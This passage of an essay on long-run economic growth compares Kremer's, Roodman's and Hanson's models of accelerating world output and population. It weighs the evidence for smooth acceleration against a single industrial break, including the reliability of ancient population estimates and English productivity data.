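Later researchers looked for the same effect in larger samples. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared fishing tools in ten Pacific societies around the time of early European contact and found simpler tools on islands with fewer people. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 small food-producing groups. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts they contained. The risk of food shortages, a rival explanation, did not account for any additional variation.

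However, *Tool use as adaptation* reports that the same researchers found that risk explained the toolkits of North American hunter-gatherers better than population size did. This fits poorly with Kremer's explanation, because everyone was a hunter-gatherer for about 99% of the million years he studied.

Archaeologists also dispute what happened in Tasmania. Kremer noted that its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. His equations cannot explain this loss because they never allow technology to decline. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* describes how it could happen. In a small group, few people know how to make each tool, and the knowledge can die with them. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites a review that found no general decline, because the Tasmanians also made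 more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. A 2016 paper by Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and two colleagues likewise concluded that the Tasmanian record contradicts the population models. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) reports that the paper found no data showing that population size directly affects the rate of innovation. Collard had also worked on the favourable study of 40 groups.

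The 2019 paper reports an experiment in which successive participants made paper planes. Flight distances improved over the generations when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four, perhaps because the extra designs overloaded people's memory. An experiment with at most four predecessors to learn from is weak evidence about millions of people over thousands of years, but it does show that access to more ideas is not enough if people cannot pick out the good ones.

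### Whether ideas crossed continents

Kremer's equation for technology counts everyone in the world as a potential contributor, but before 1492 an inventor in Mexico could do nothing for a farmer in France. Korotayev regards this as one of the main reasons social scientists have rejected hyperbolic models of world population.

He replies that most people already lived in one connected system. Wheat, barley, cattle and sheep spread from the Middle East to East Asia in the third millennium BCE, and by the end of the first millennium BCE the system included the vast majority of people. This fits Kremer's estimate that about 97% of the world's people lived in the Old World in 1500, which means the isolated regions hardly affect the world total. However, part of Korotayev's argument is circular, because he also infers early contact from the hyperbolic growth that contact is supposed to explain.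 The spread of crops and animals is better evidence of early contact.

Ideas also travelled slowly. Korotayev estimates that major innovations took centuries to spread across the system before the Common Era, decades in the second millennium CE and only years by the late 19th century. Kremer's theory allows for delays, but growth would then depend partly on how many people were alive centuries earlier. His population estimates are at least 200 years apart for most of the period before 1000, which is too far apart to reveal such a lag.

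### How much institutions matter

Even when ideas move freely, people may invent more under some institutions than others. Kremer's g includes this effect, and he holds it constant because he expects its ups and downs to average out over very long periods. But when he ended his data series in 1960, he found evidence of a break around 1800, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. He suggested that research productivity had risen for social or economic reasons, or that a group of related inventions had arrived together.

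Jones tried to measure how much institutions contributed. His paper, an early version of an article published in 2001, simulates the world from 25,000 BCE in steps of 25 years. People divide their time between work and raising children, and some workers look for new ideas. By the 20th century, the number of new ideas per year has risen 110,000-fold. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, and the contribution of earlier ideas to later ones for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from what Jones calls property rights, meaning the share of output that goes to inventors. If this share had stayed at its 19th-century level, the Industrial Revolution would have come more than 300 years later.

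This is weaker evidence than it seems that institutions mattered more than population, because Jones had no historical record of the share. He assumed 5% for the 20th century and worked out the earlier values that would make the simulated population match the real one. The factor of 245 may therefore include schooling, scientific method and anything else that made people more inventive. Before 1900, property rights and population contributed about equally. In another run Jones kept the share constant, and thousands of years of slow growth still ended in an industrial revolution. In his model, then, the feedback between people and ideas is enough to produce the acceleration, but institutions greatly affect when it happens. The simulation is less reliable for later periods. In it, population growth peaks in 2025, about sixty years too late, and world population levels off above 25 billion.

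### Why China did not industrialise first

By the estimates Kremer used, China had 330 million people in 1800 and Europe had 180 million. If more people mean more ideas, we might expect China to have industrialised first.

Kremer's main answer is that the country where something is invented need not be the one that benefits most from it. He compares Belgium with Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Belgium had fewer people but was richer, because its skills and institutions let it use technology from around the world. As long as ideas eventually spread, a country's own population does not determine how fast it grows. This makes the theory harder to test, because comparisons between connected countries can neither confirm nor refute it, so the evidence depends heavily on isolated regions.

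Kremer also allows for the possibility that poverty makes people less inventive. Suppose a country has more people because of customs that favour large families rather than better technology. Its people will be poorer, and each may be less likely to invent anything. With α at two-thirds, the larger population produces fewer inventions in total only if a person's chance of inventing rises faster than the cube of income. Doubling the population cuts income per person by 21%, and 0.79 cubed is about one half. If the chance of inventing were proportional to the cube of income, twice as many people would each be half as likely to invent, and the total would stay the same.

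The loop would still work over time, because population growth that follows better technology leaves income where it was. Kremer accepts that institutions can matter more than population in comparisons between countries or over shorter periods. His theory can therefore help explain why growth sped up worldwide, but not why industry began in Britain.

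## World output since 10,000 BCE and Roodman's statistical model

Kremer tested his theory on population because no series of world output went back nearly as far. Roodman prefers output, which he considers a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. He assembled estimates of gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and fitted a version of the hyperbolic rule that includes random variation. By his preferred estimate, GWP has a 50% chance of becoming infinite by 2047. He finished the paper in 2020 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

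### Putting a dollar value on the ancient world

Long GWP series multiply an estimate of population by an estimate of income per person. Most of the income figures originated with the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose book *The World Economy* (2001) gave world totals for the year 1 and fuller data from 1500 onward. His figures are in 1990 dollars and value goods at the same prices everywhere, so a sack of rice counts for as much in India as in France. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, still uses a 2010 version of Maddison's database, joined to newer sources to cover the years 1 to 2025.

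In 1998 the economist Brad De Long extended the record back to one million BCE, in a paper reprinted as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014). He used Kremer's population figures to estimate income from population growth. Between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per person. From 5000 BCE to 1345, population grew by an average of only 0.07% a year, which by the same relationship puts income per person about $80 above the level at which population would stop growing. Skeletons support this estimate of severe poverty, since men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 today.

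De Long then multiplied the growth in income since 1800 by four, because he estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes to kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, and ordinary statistics don't measure the benefit of this wider choice. He called the adjustment somewhat arbitrary and also published a series without it.

Roodman rejected both steps. The link between income and population growth comes from a period when the world was escaping the Malthusian economy, so it may not hold for the millennia before. It also matched poorly with figures Maddison published later, in which income fell from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000. De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494. Roodman rejected the fourfold adjustment for new goods because variety must have increased before 1800 too, and nobody knows by how much. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP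 per capita changed over human history?*, also drops this adjustment but otherwise follows De Long, because the alternative based on Maddison's assumptions simply assumes income was constant before 1500.

For his own series, Roodman used Maddison's figures where they exist and set income in 10,000 BCE at $400 per person a year, Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence. With 4 million people, that makes a GWP of $1.6 billion. For dates in between that had only a population estimate, he assumed that income rose and fell with population. This probably causes at least one error, because the series shows income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans grew richer after the Black Death.

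*Economists vs Historians on Economic History*, a post on the ancient historian's blog Book and Sword, disputes the idea that income per person did not grow before 1800. That objection matters a great deal for the history of living standards but much less for GWP, because between 10,000 BCE and 1700, population in Roodman's series multiplies by 150 and income per person by only 1.6. The ancient part of the series is therefore close to a population series in dollars, and any errors in the population counts carry over into it.

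### Fifteen doublings

The table shows when GWP reached each doubling of its starting value, interpolating between Roodman's estimates.

| GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | Approximate date | Years since previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 3850 BCE | 6,150 |
| 6.4 | 2880 BCE | 970 |
| 12.8 | 1860 BCE | 1,020 |
| 25.6 | 900 BCE | 960 |
| 51 | 420 BCE | 480 |
| 102 | 820 CE | 1,240 |
| 205 | 1420 | 600 |
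| 410 | 1706 | 290 |
| 819 | 1832 | 126 |
| 1,638 | 1888 | 56 |
| 3,277 | 1921 | 33 |
| 6,554 | 1954 | 33 |
| 13,107 | 1969 | 15 |
| 26,214 | 1988 | 19 |
| 52,429 | 2009 | 21 |

Doublings of world output became much faster over time, but not steadily. Three in a row took about a thousand years each, and the one that spans the fall of Rome took longer than any of the four before it. The fastest doubling ended in 1969. Doublings have slowed since then, and the last full doubling in the data took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

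### A growth rule with shocks

Roodman adds two terms to the hyperbolic rule, with y now standing for GWP:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock.

The constant δ is depreciation, the rate at which an economy would shrink if it stopped reinvesting. Roodman estimates it at about −0.003% a year, too small to distinguish from zero. Buildings and machines wear out far faster, but the estimate makes sense if most of what humanity accumulates over thousands of years is ideas.

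The shocks stand for everything the rule leaves out, such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. They arrive continuously, and each changes GWP and therefore all later growth. If a catastrophe halves GWP and B is 0.55, the first term of the equation falls by about a third, so the smaller economy also grows more slowly from then on. An early invention has the opposite effect, and its benefits compound.

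Roodman simulated alternative histories by starting the equation in 10,000 BCE with GWP at $1.6 billion and drawing random shocks. In a set of twenty, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not exploded by the year 5000 CE. In a larger set of 10,000, actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Real history is therefore quite typical of the histories the equation generates, but this test is easier to pass than it sounds because the simulated take-offs are thousands of years apart.

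### Why not simply fit a curve

Most earlier studies fitted a smooth hyperbola to the data and treated each point's distance from the curve as error. In a comment on Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman points out that any shape, even the Manhattan skyline, will fit if the errors can take any form. A model is testable only if it specifies what the errors should look like. If they are supposed to be independent, a long run of errors in the same direction is evidence that the model is wrong.

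The uneven spacing of the data worsens the problem with Kremer's treatment of errors, since the first two estimates are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. Roodman used stochastic calculus, a branch of mathematics for quantities that change randomly at every instant. This lets one rule cover intervals of any length.

To check his method, Roodman simulated histories in which B was 0.552 and tried to recover that number from data spaced like the real series. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. The comparison favored Roodman's method because his own model had generated the data, and he acknowledges that theory guaranteed the result.

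The equation also follows from standard growth theory, which makes it less arbitrary than a curve chosen for its fit. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Reinvestment first doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains 4 units instead of 1, rising from 2 to 6. Since each input has tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36. In the next round each input rises from 6 to 42, and output grows by a factor of 49.

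Robert Solow's growth model, which economists have taught since the 1950s, avoids this by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output. The model's constant growth follows from that assumption. When Roodman let output affect every input, steady growth almost never occurred. He simulated two such economies whose initial stocks of technology, capital and skills differed by 0.3%. One stagnated for thousands of years and then exploded around 1800, while the other declined forever.

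### An explosion in 2047, or in 2022

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That is eleven standard errors above zero, the value for exponential growth. Starting from 2019 GWP, the model gives a 50% chance that GWP reaches infinity by 2047 and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that it never does. The 95% confidence interval for the median year is plus or minus 16 years. All these figures assume that the equation is correct, which is the main source of doubt.

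The date depends on the choice of data, as the table shows.

| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From one million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From one million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred data, but ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
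| De Long's figures from 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Roodman gives two reasons for his preference. Before humans developed language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, ideas could hardly spread, so the same equation may not apply to that period. Annual figures include short-lived booms and recessions, so high GWP tends to precede slow growth, which biases B downward. Both reasons are sensible, but leaving out the annual figures brings the projected explosion forward by 26 years.

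Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the median year. Roodman multiplied every estimate by a factor that grew with its uncertainty, from close to 1 today to 2.7 in 10,000 BCE, and the median moved to 2043. Dividing by the same factors moved it to 2050.

Recent data matter much more. With data through 2000, the model projected an explosion in 2031. With data through 2019, it projected one in 2047, still 28 years away, because growth had fallen far short of what the equation required. Since the projected date moved back 16 years between the two estimates, it is not a good guide to timing. De Long's figures gave a date of 2022, which passed without an explosion.

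### Where the equation fails

Roodman's fitted equation predicts the growth rate at the start of any period from GWP at that time. The table compares this predicted rate with average growth over the period.

| Period | Expected growth at the start (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
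| 1950–1960 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Growth was faster than Roodman's model predicts for most of the industrial era and has been slower since about 1980. At the 2019 level of gross world product (GWP), the model predicts annual growth of 7%, about double the present rate.

Roodman ran a stricter test by predicting each observation only from earlier ones. When the model is fitted to data up to 1700, actual GWP in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. GWP in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile, even though each prediction takes into account the fast growth before it. The four observations from 1990 to 2019 are all at low percentiles. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. He concludes that 19th-century growth departed from the earlier pattern and that recent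 growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

The random shocks in the fitted equation become larger as the economy grows. By 2019 a typical shock moves annual growth by about 10 percentage points, but in Roodman's data, annual growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1951 to 2019. With shocks this large, a decade of disappointing growth hardly counts against the model. Roodman chose this form of randomness because it keeps the equations solvable, and he warns that it may misrepresent how random history has been.

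The model does worst with income per person. B is estimated at 1.7, and a typical simulated history that starts from $400 in 10,000 BCE explodes by about 6800 BCE. Income was nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose steeply, and an equation with a single variable cannot produce both. The Malthusian explanation for the flat part needs at least two variables, population and technology, so that population growth can absorb the gains from technology. The model fails similarly on income in France, which Roodman uses to represent the richest economies because its records go back so far.

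When the GWP series starts at one million BCE and uses annual figures after 1950, the fitted model implies that humanity had only a 2% chance of ever taking off. Roodman suggests that we may have been lucky, and that nobody would be around to study histories in which growth never took off. He also suggests that the model is incomplete, which is more likely given its other failures.

### What a predicted infinity can mean

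Roodman's smooth curve, which goes to infinity in 2047, puts GWP at $500 trillion in 2037 and about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046, more than 400 times its 2019 level. Reaching $500 trillion by 2037 would require average growth of 11% a year from 2019. Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, but he doesn't think the absurdity of that prediction refutes the model.

One possibility is that the model has left the range in which it works. Newton's laws are accurate at everyday speeds but fail near the speed of light, where effects they leave out become large. Roodman's model similarly leaves out the time innovation takes, and including it makes the projection enormous rather than infinite. The model also assumes that people never change their behaviour, so they save and invest by the same rules at 1% growth as at 1,000%. This assumption causes little error in an economy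 that is settling down, but much more in one that is changing beyond recognition.

Physical limits are the most serious omission. Roodman follows the economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly, who stressed that all production turns concentrated, useful energy into dispersed energy. The Earth receives useful energy from the sun and from its own interior at a limited rate, which effectively caps output. Standard growth models leave out this cap because production in them doesn't use up its inputs. In principle, the value of output could keep growing, because it depends on what people want and they might come to want things that take hardly any energy, but Roodman considers this possibility academic.

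Adding a fixed stock of natural resources to the model does not stop the explosion. It reduces the return on the other inputs, but technology more than makes up for that. The result changes when economic activity consumes the resources. In one simulation, Roodman let them renew by 0.1% a year while production drew them down in proportion to output. Renewal outpaced depletion for thousands of years, and the extra resources made the take-off come about a millennium earlier. Then output soared, the stock of resources plummeted, and output fell to zero with it.

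The simulated collapse follows from harsh assumptions. Depletion depends on output, so it does not slow as resources become scarce, and nobody conserves resources or finds substitutes. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that a collapse is coming, and Roodman hopes that it is unrealistic. It does show that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without predicting infinite output, so the infinities in the simplest models are not enough reason to dismiss all such models.

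Roodman expects that if the long-run pattern continues, growth will speed up again without becoming infinite, and he thinks artificial intelligence is the most likely cause. He takes the infinities in his model as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could soar, crash or do one after the other. The data give some support to the idea that it could soar, though less since 1969. The idea that it could crash comes from theory, because GWP has mostly risen for 12,000 years and the series contains no global collapse from which to estimate the odds of one.

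### One equation for all of history

Garfinkel doubted that a single variable, some noise and a few fixed numbers could describe ten thousand years of varied history, and thought that "we may in fact just be very ignorant". Roodman replied that ignorance is a reason to consult more than one kind of forecast. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished an inside view, which reasons from the details of a case, from an outside view, which asks how similar cases have turned out. They found that adding the outside view improves predictions. For the world economy, the inside view is that population growth will fade, poor countries will finish catching up, and growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman offers his model as a challenge to that view, not a replacement for it.

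Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the exponent B equals 1, as in Kremer's simple model. Roodman also replied that any value above zero makes growth accelerate towards a singularity, so rejecting 1 does not rule out such acceleration.

A harder objection, which Kremer also faced, is that the estimate of B would be above zero even if growth had accelerated only once. Suppose an economy grows by 0.05% a year until 1800 and by 3% a year ever after. The hyperbolic rule will fit this history far better than a single exponential curve, but it will wrongly predict an explosion. Roodman's formal test compares his model only with growth at one constant average rate throughout history, an alternative that hardly anyone defends. He concedes it is quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over. He also concedes that,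 with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may add little to an informal argument.

Roodman still thinks the model should affect expectations. Its distribution of future GWP has such a long upper tail that the average is infinite. Anyone who gives the model even a tiny probability, and a conventional forecast the rest, also gets an infinite average. The arithmetic is correct, but the infinite average comes from outcomes that physics rules out. This leaves a more modest claim, that a forecaster who expects 2% or 3% growth for the rest of the century should assign more probability to very different outcomes.

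## Continuous acceleration or a few sudden jumps

Von Foerster, Kremer and Roodman each fitted one rule to the whole of the past, while historians usually divide it into eras separated by revolutions. The surviving estimates allow three readings. Growth may have accelerated smoothly all along. It may have been roughly constant within each of a few eras, or growth modes, and jumped from one to the next. Or it may have stayed near zero until a single break around the Industrial Revolution. *A note on historical economic growth* treats as undisputed that growth has been by far the fastest in the industrial era, but leaves open whether continuous acceleration or a new growth mode produced it. Forecasts depend on the answer, because a single break in the past gives little reason to expect another.

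### The case for smooth acceleration

In the 2020 post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel argued that a single break explains the evidence at least as well as smooth acceleration. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended smooth acceleration in the discussion under the post, first on the grounds that it is simpler. Roodman's rule needs only a few numbers to describe 12,000 years, whereas a series of three exponentials needs a level and a growth rate for each era, and a model with more numbers to adjust ought to fit better. Christiano also suspects that people take the three eras seriously only because they grew up hearing about an agricultural and an industrial revolution.

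His best evidence comes from the years after 1500, when growth sped up over several centuries. Roodman's series shows steadily shorter doubling times between 1420 and 1921, which a sudden switch from one constant rate to another would not produce. Garfinkel replies that a break could easily take a few hundred years to affect the whole world economy, because new methods spread unevenly, and that most population figures before 1800 are still guesses.

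For earlier periods, Christiano makes a rough calculation. Suppose the world grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. The same pace over the previous 10,000 years would have meant 13,000-fold growth, but the usual population estimates imply about fiftyfold. Growth must therefore have sped up well before industrialization. But if the world only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same extrapolation gives a hundredfold, and most of the evidence for an early acceleration disappears. Christiano accepts that the figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong by that much.

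### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a series of eras to two million years of world output. He revised the paper in 2000. From 10,000 BCE on he used De Long's series, and for earlier dates he substituted newer population estimates, which gave him 54 data points. His first model adds up several exponentials:

y = a₁ × 2^(t/d₁) + a₂ × 2^(t/d₂) + ...

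Here each d is a doubling time and each a sets the size of a term. The slowest-growing term is by far the largest at first, so the total grows at its rate. A faster-growing term starts out tiny but overtakes the slower one, and the total then grows at the faster term's rate.

Hanson needed four exponential terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. He put their average error at 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the exponentials because the four together have eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola has two or three.

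The term that doubles every 58 years matches no obvious era. Hanson thought it was there only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a simple sum allows. He therefore tried a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

y = (x₁^p + x₂^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary sum. The faster mode takes over almost at once if p is large and very slowly if p is close to zero. The growth rate of y is always an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x₁^p and x₂^p. Three modes now fitted slightly better than four had before, with the same number of adjustable values.

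| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | p for the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

With these values, farming's weight in the average rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, and industry's does so in about 430. The farming transition took longer in years but was much sharper when measured in doublings of the economy, because 2,400 years is less than three doublings at the farming rate, while 430 years is 68 doublings at the industrial rate. Hanson attributes the difference to how the modes interacted. Farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, so farming replaced hunting. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and industrial techniques improved farms.

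Roodman objects that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, means the seeds of every later revolution already existed at the start. A thousand years before 1903, the term that doubles every 15 years would have been smaller by a factor of about 10^20, far less than a millionth of one person's output. Hanson suggests a more sensible interpretation, in which a faster mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He points to scientific journals as a possible early trace of the industrial mode. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. He regards this as weak evidence that scientific networks drive the present mode.

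### What three modes can support

To project the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones had. The farming economy doubled about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of one to two and a half weeks. In his illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

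Hanson called the estimate remarkably precise, but it rests on only two transitions between three growth modes. He added a third comparison, between hunting and the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. The ratio of doubling times is similar to the other two, but brain size is not a measure of economic output.

The hunting mode also has very little data behind it. The only two estimates for dates before 10,000 BCE are about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million in 750,000 BCE. To grow from 10,000 people to the 4 million usually assumed for 10,000 BCE, the population had to double every 230,000 years, so the mode's doubling time depends almost entirely on those two rough guesses. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson later described the data for the forager and early farming eras as pretty poor.

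The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is doubtful for a different reason. World output has never doubled nearly that fast. The model approaches that pace only as the transition ends, but at the midpoint, in 2020, growth should have been about 5.5% a year, halfway between the farming and industrial rates. It averaged 3.6% in Roodman's data for 2010 to 2019. Hanson's figures include De Long's fourfold adjustment for new goods, but that adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year when spread over two centuries.

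Other choices give very different projections. The four-term sum fits nearly as well, and its next doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years. The date is even less certain. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings of total output, the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings of the dominant term moves the date to 2067 or 2075. When Hanson fitted the three-mode model to data that ended in 1900, it gave almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but put the transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson is more cautious in the abstract of another version of the paper, writing that the evidence "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days.

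Garfinkel thinks that anyone fully convinced by the growth-mode reading should consider at least one more jump more likely than not. That seems a fair inference from two past jumps, though two are far too few to settle the next one's size or date. Roodman points out that the same logic extends to further jumps. A mode in which the economy doubles in days could give way within days to one in which it doubles in seconds, so a sequence of exponentials can produce much the same outcome as hyperbolic growth.

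### Garfinkel's test of the years before industry

Everyone agrees that growth rose sharply after 1700. Garfinkel therefore looked for acceleration before then, which Kremer's theory predicts and a theory of a single industrial break does not. He fitted the hyperbolic rule to population estimates that begin in 10,000 BCE. For data up to 1700, the confidence interval for the scale exponent B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. As he added later data, B did not become clearly greater than zero until the data reached about 1750.

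Giving longer intervals more weight produced a B above zero for most of the record. But this result came mainly from the single interval between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, which covers the beginnings of farming. When he left that interval out, the evidence of acceleration disappeared again.

This is good evidence against a B of 1 but much weaker evidence against acceleration, since a B of 0.3 is well inside the interval. Garfinkel wrote that with accurate data, he would count a B not significantly below 0.5 as consistent with hyperbolic growth, and his interval ends at about that value.

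Roodman, replying in the comments, doubted that the years before industry should count for nearly all the evidence. The theory that growth comes from a rising stock of ideas owes much to the economist Paul Romer, who developed it to explain modern economies, so modern data bear on it too. Garfinkel had also complained that Kremer leaves out institutions and culture. Roodman answered that "technology" in growth theory means anything that raises output from given inputs, including better institutions, and that larger populations may try out more institutions.

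Garfinkel's sympathy for a single break comes mostly from history. Most of the key inventions came from Britain, which had perhaps a thirtieth as many people as China, a puzzle that Kremer also faced. South Korea has for long periods grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea, so bad institutions can hold growth down whatever the population. Energy may also have limited growth, since before coal nearly all of it came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned. The economic historian Robert Allen has described how several such barriers could fall together. Trade raised British wages, high wages made it profitable to replace workers with machines, and cheap coal powered the machines.

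Christiano counters that a long list of causes makes a sudden break less likely, because causes that change independently would produce gradual growth. A sudden break would require something to make them change together. Allen's story includes such a link, but Garfinkel admits that accounts of this kind are never fully satisfying, and he considers a single break only about as plausible as a noisy hyperbola.

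### How little anyone knows about ancient populations

These tests can be no more reliable than their population figures, most of which go back to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*. Newberry traces both Kremer's and Maddison's early estimates to the atlas, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Garfinkel concluded that Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an old book.

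Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examines how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their figures. They admitted the problem, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." For Burma they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 on, but they gave population figures back to 400 BCE. They assumed that Afghanistan had half as many people as Iran in every year before 1900. In their atlas, more than a third of the countries grow by the same percentage between the years 1 and 1000.

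Rounding adds to the uncertainty. The atlas's figures show Portugal growing by 39% in the 15th century, but the unrounded growth could have been from 19% to 58%. Some errors in single countries cancel out in a world total, but errors from shared assumptions do not, and one of those assumptions directly affects the shape of the curve.

McEvedy and Jones believed that population grew at a constant rate until late medieval times, and they defended their low total for the year 1 partly by arguing that it fitted an exponential curve better. Anyone who finds exponential growth in these data may be rediscovering what the compilers assumed. This weakens any test on the same numbers, including Garfinkel's regression, which he did not trust much himself.

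Guinnane also shows how conclusions about later growth can depend on such figures. A 2011 study by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian found that the arrival of the potato increased Old World populations. For many African countries, the study used population figures that were shares of a regional total, so all the countries in a region had the same growth rate in the data. When Guinnane removed these countries, the potato's effect was no longer statistically significant. Garfinkel had suggested that new crops from the Americas caused much of the population surge after 1500, which would make the surge a one-off event and not part of a trend. The potato may still have contributed, but this evidence for its effect is fragile.

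Archaeologists can estimate population growth without the atlas. They count radiocarbon-dated charcoal, bones and other remains from each period, assuming that more people leave more remains, and correct for the greater loss of older material. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* finds that human populations grew by about 0.04% a year during most of the past 12,000 years, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than those still foraging at the same time.

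Even without acceleration, that rate would have turned 4 million people in 10,000 BCE into about 220 million by the year 1, which is close to the usual estimates. The equal rates for farmers and foragers also count against Hanson's sharp farming transition. But the constant rate is a long-run average, and in many of the regional records Garfinkel looked at, population surged within a few thousand years and then levelled off or fell. Christiano doubts that the method can track growth while people are changing how they live, since settled farmers leave different remains from foragers. Garfinkel put the chance that radiocarbon data are useless for this question at about one in three.

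### England from 1250 to 1870

England has much better records, and Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity, meaning output from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Wages alone are misleading because, in a Malthusian economy, they also rise when plague kills many workers. In the simplest version of their model,

wage = constant × A / L^λ,

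where A is productivity, L is the number of workers and λ measures how strongly crowding on the land lowers wages. They estimated λ from the Black Death. The changes in wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s give a value of about 0.7, so halving the number of workers raises wages by about 62%.

Between 1300 and 1450 the population fell by half and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. During the 17th century, population and wages began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

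The most likely start date is 1600, but it is uncertain. In the simplest model, the probability that growth began before 1680 is 73%. This counts against the theory that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 started growth by making property more secure. An earlier start fits better with explanations such as printing, overseas trade and the decline of feudalism, though we can't tell from the dates which of these mattered.

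The size of the later acceleration depends heavily on what the model includes.

| Model | Before 1600 | 1600–1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Land, labour and capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| The same, with land becoming less important | 0% | 2% | 5% |

*Average productivity growth per decade.*

The last row is the preferred estimate. Land mattered less after 1760 because coal replaced energy from fields and forests. Energy use in England and Wales rose from 65 petajoules around 1560 to 1,835 around 1850, and coal supplied nearly all of the increase. So there was a large break in how the economy worked, but much of it appears in the model as a decline in the importance of land rather than as faster productivity growth.

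The English evidence is strongest against the idea that growth began with steam engines. It does not settle whether growth jumped or accelerated smoothly, because Bouscasse and colleagues assume a constant average rate within each period and fix the second break at 1810 in advance. It also does not rule out Kremer's very slow early growth. They calculate that his population figures imply productivity growth of 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is well within their margin of error. England was also a small part of the world, and might have started growing by adopting ideas from elsewhere.

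### A break that comes from slow growth

Unified growth theory, which Oded Galor and David Weil developed around 2000, tries to explain the long standstill and the break with a single model. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, sets out Galor's version. Technology improves faster when there are more people, as in Kremer's theory, but also when people are better educated:

growth rate of technology = φ(education, population).

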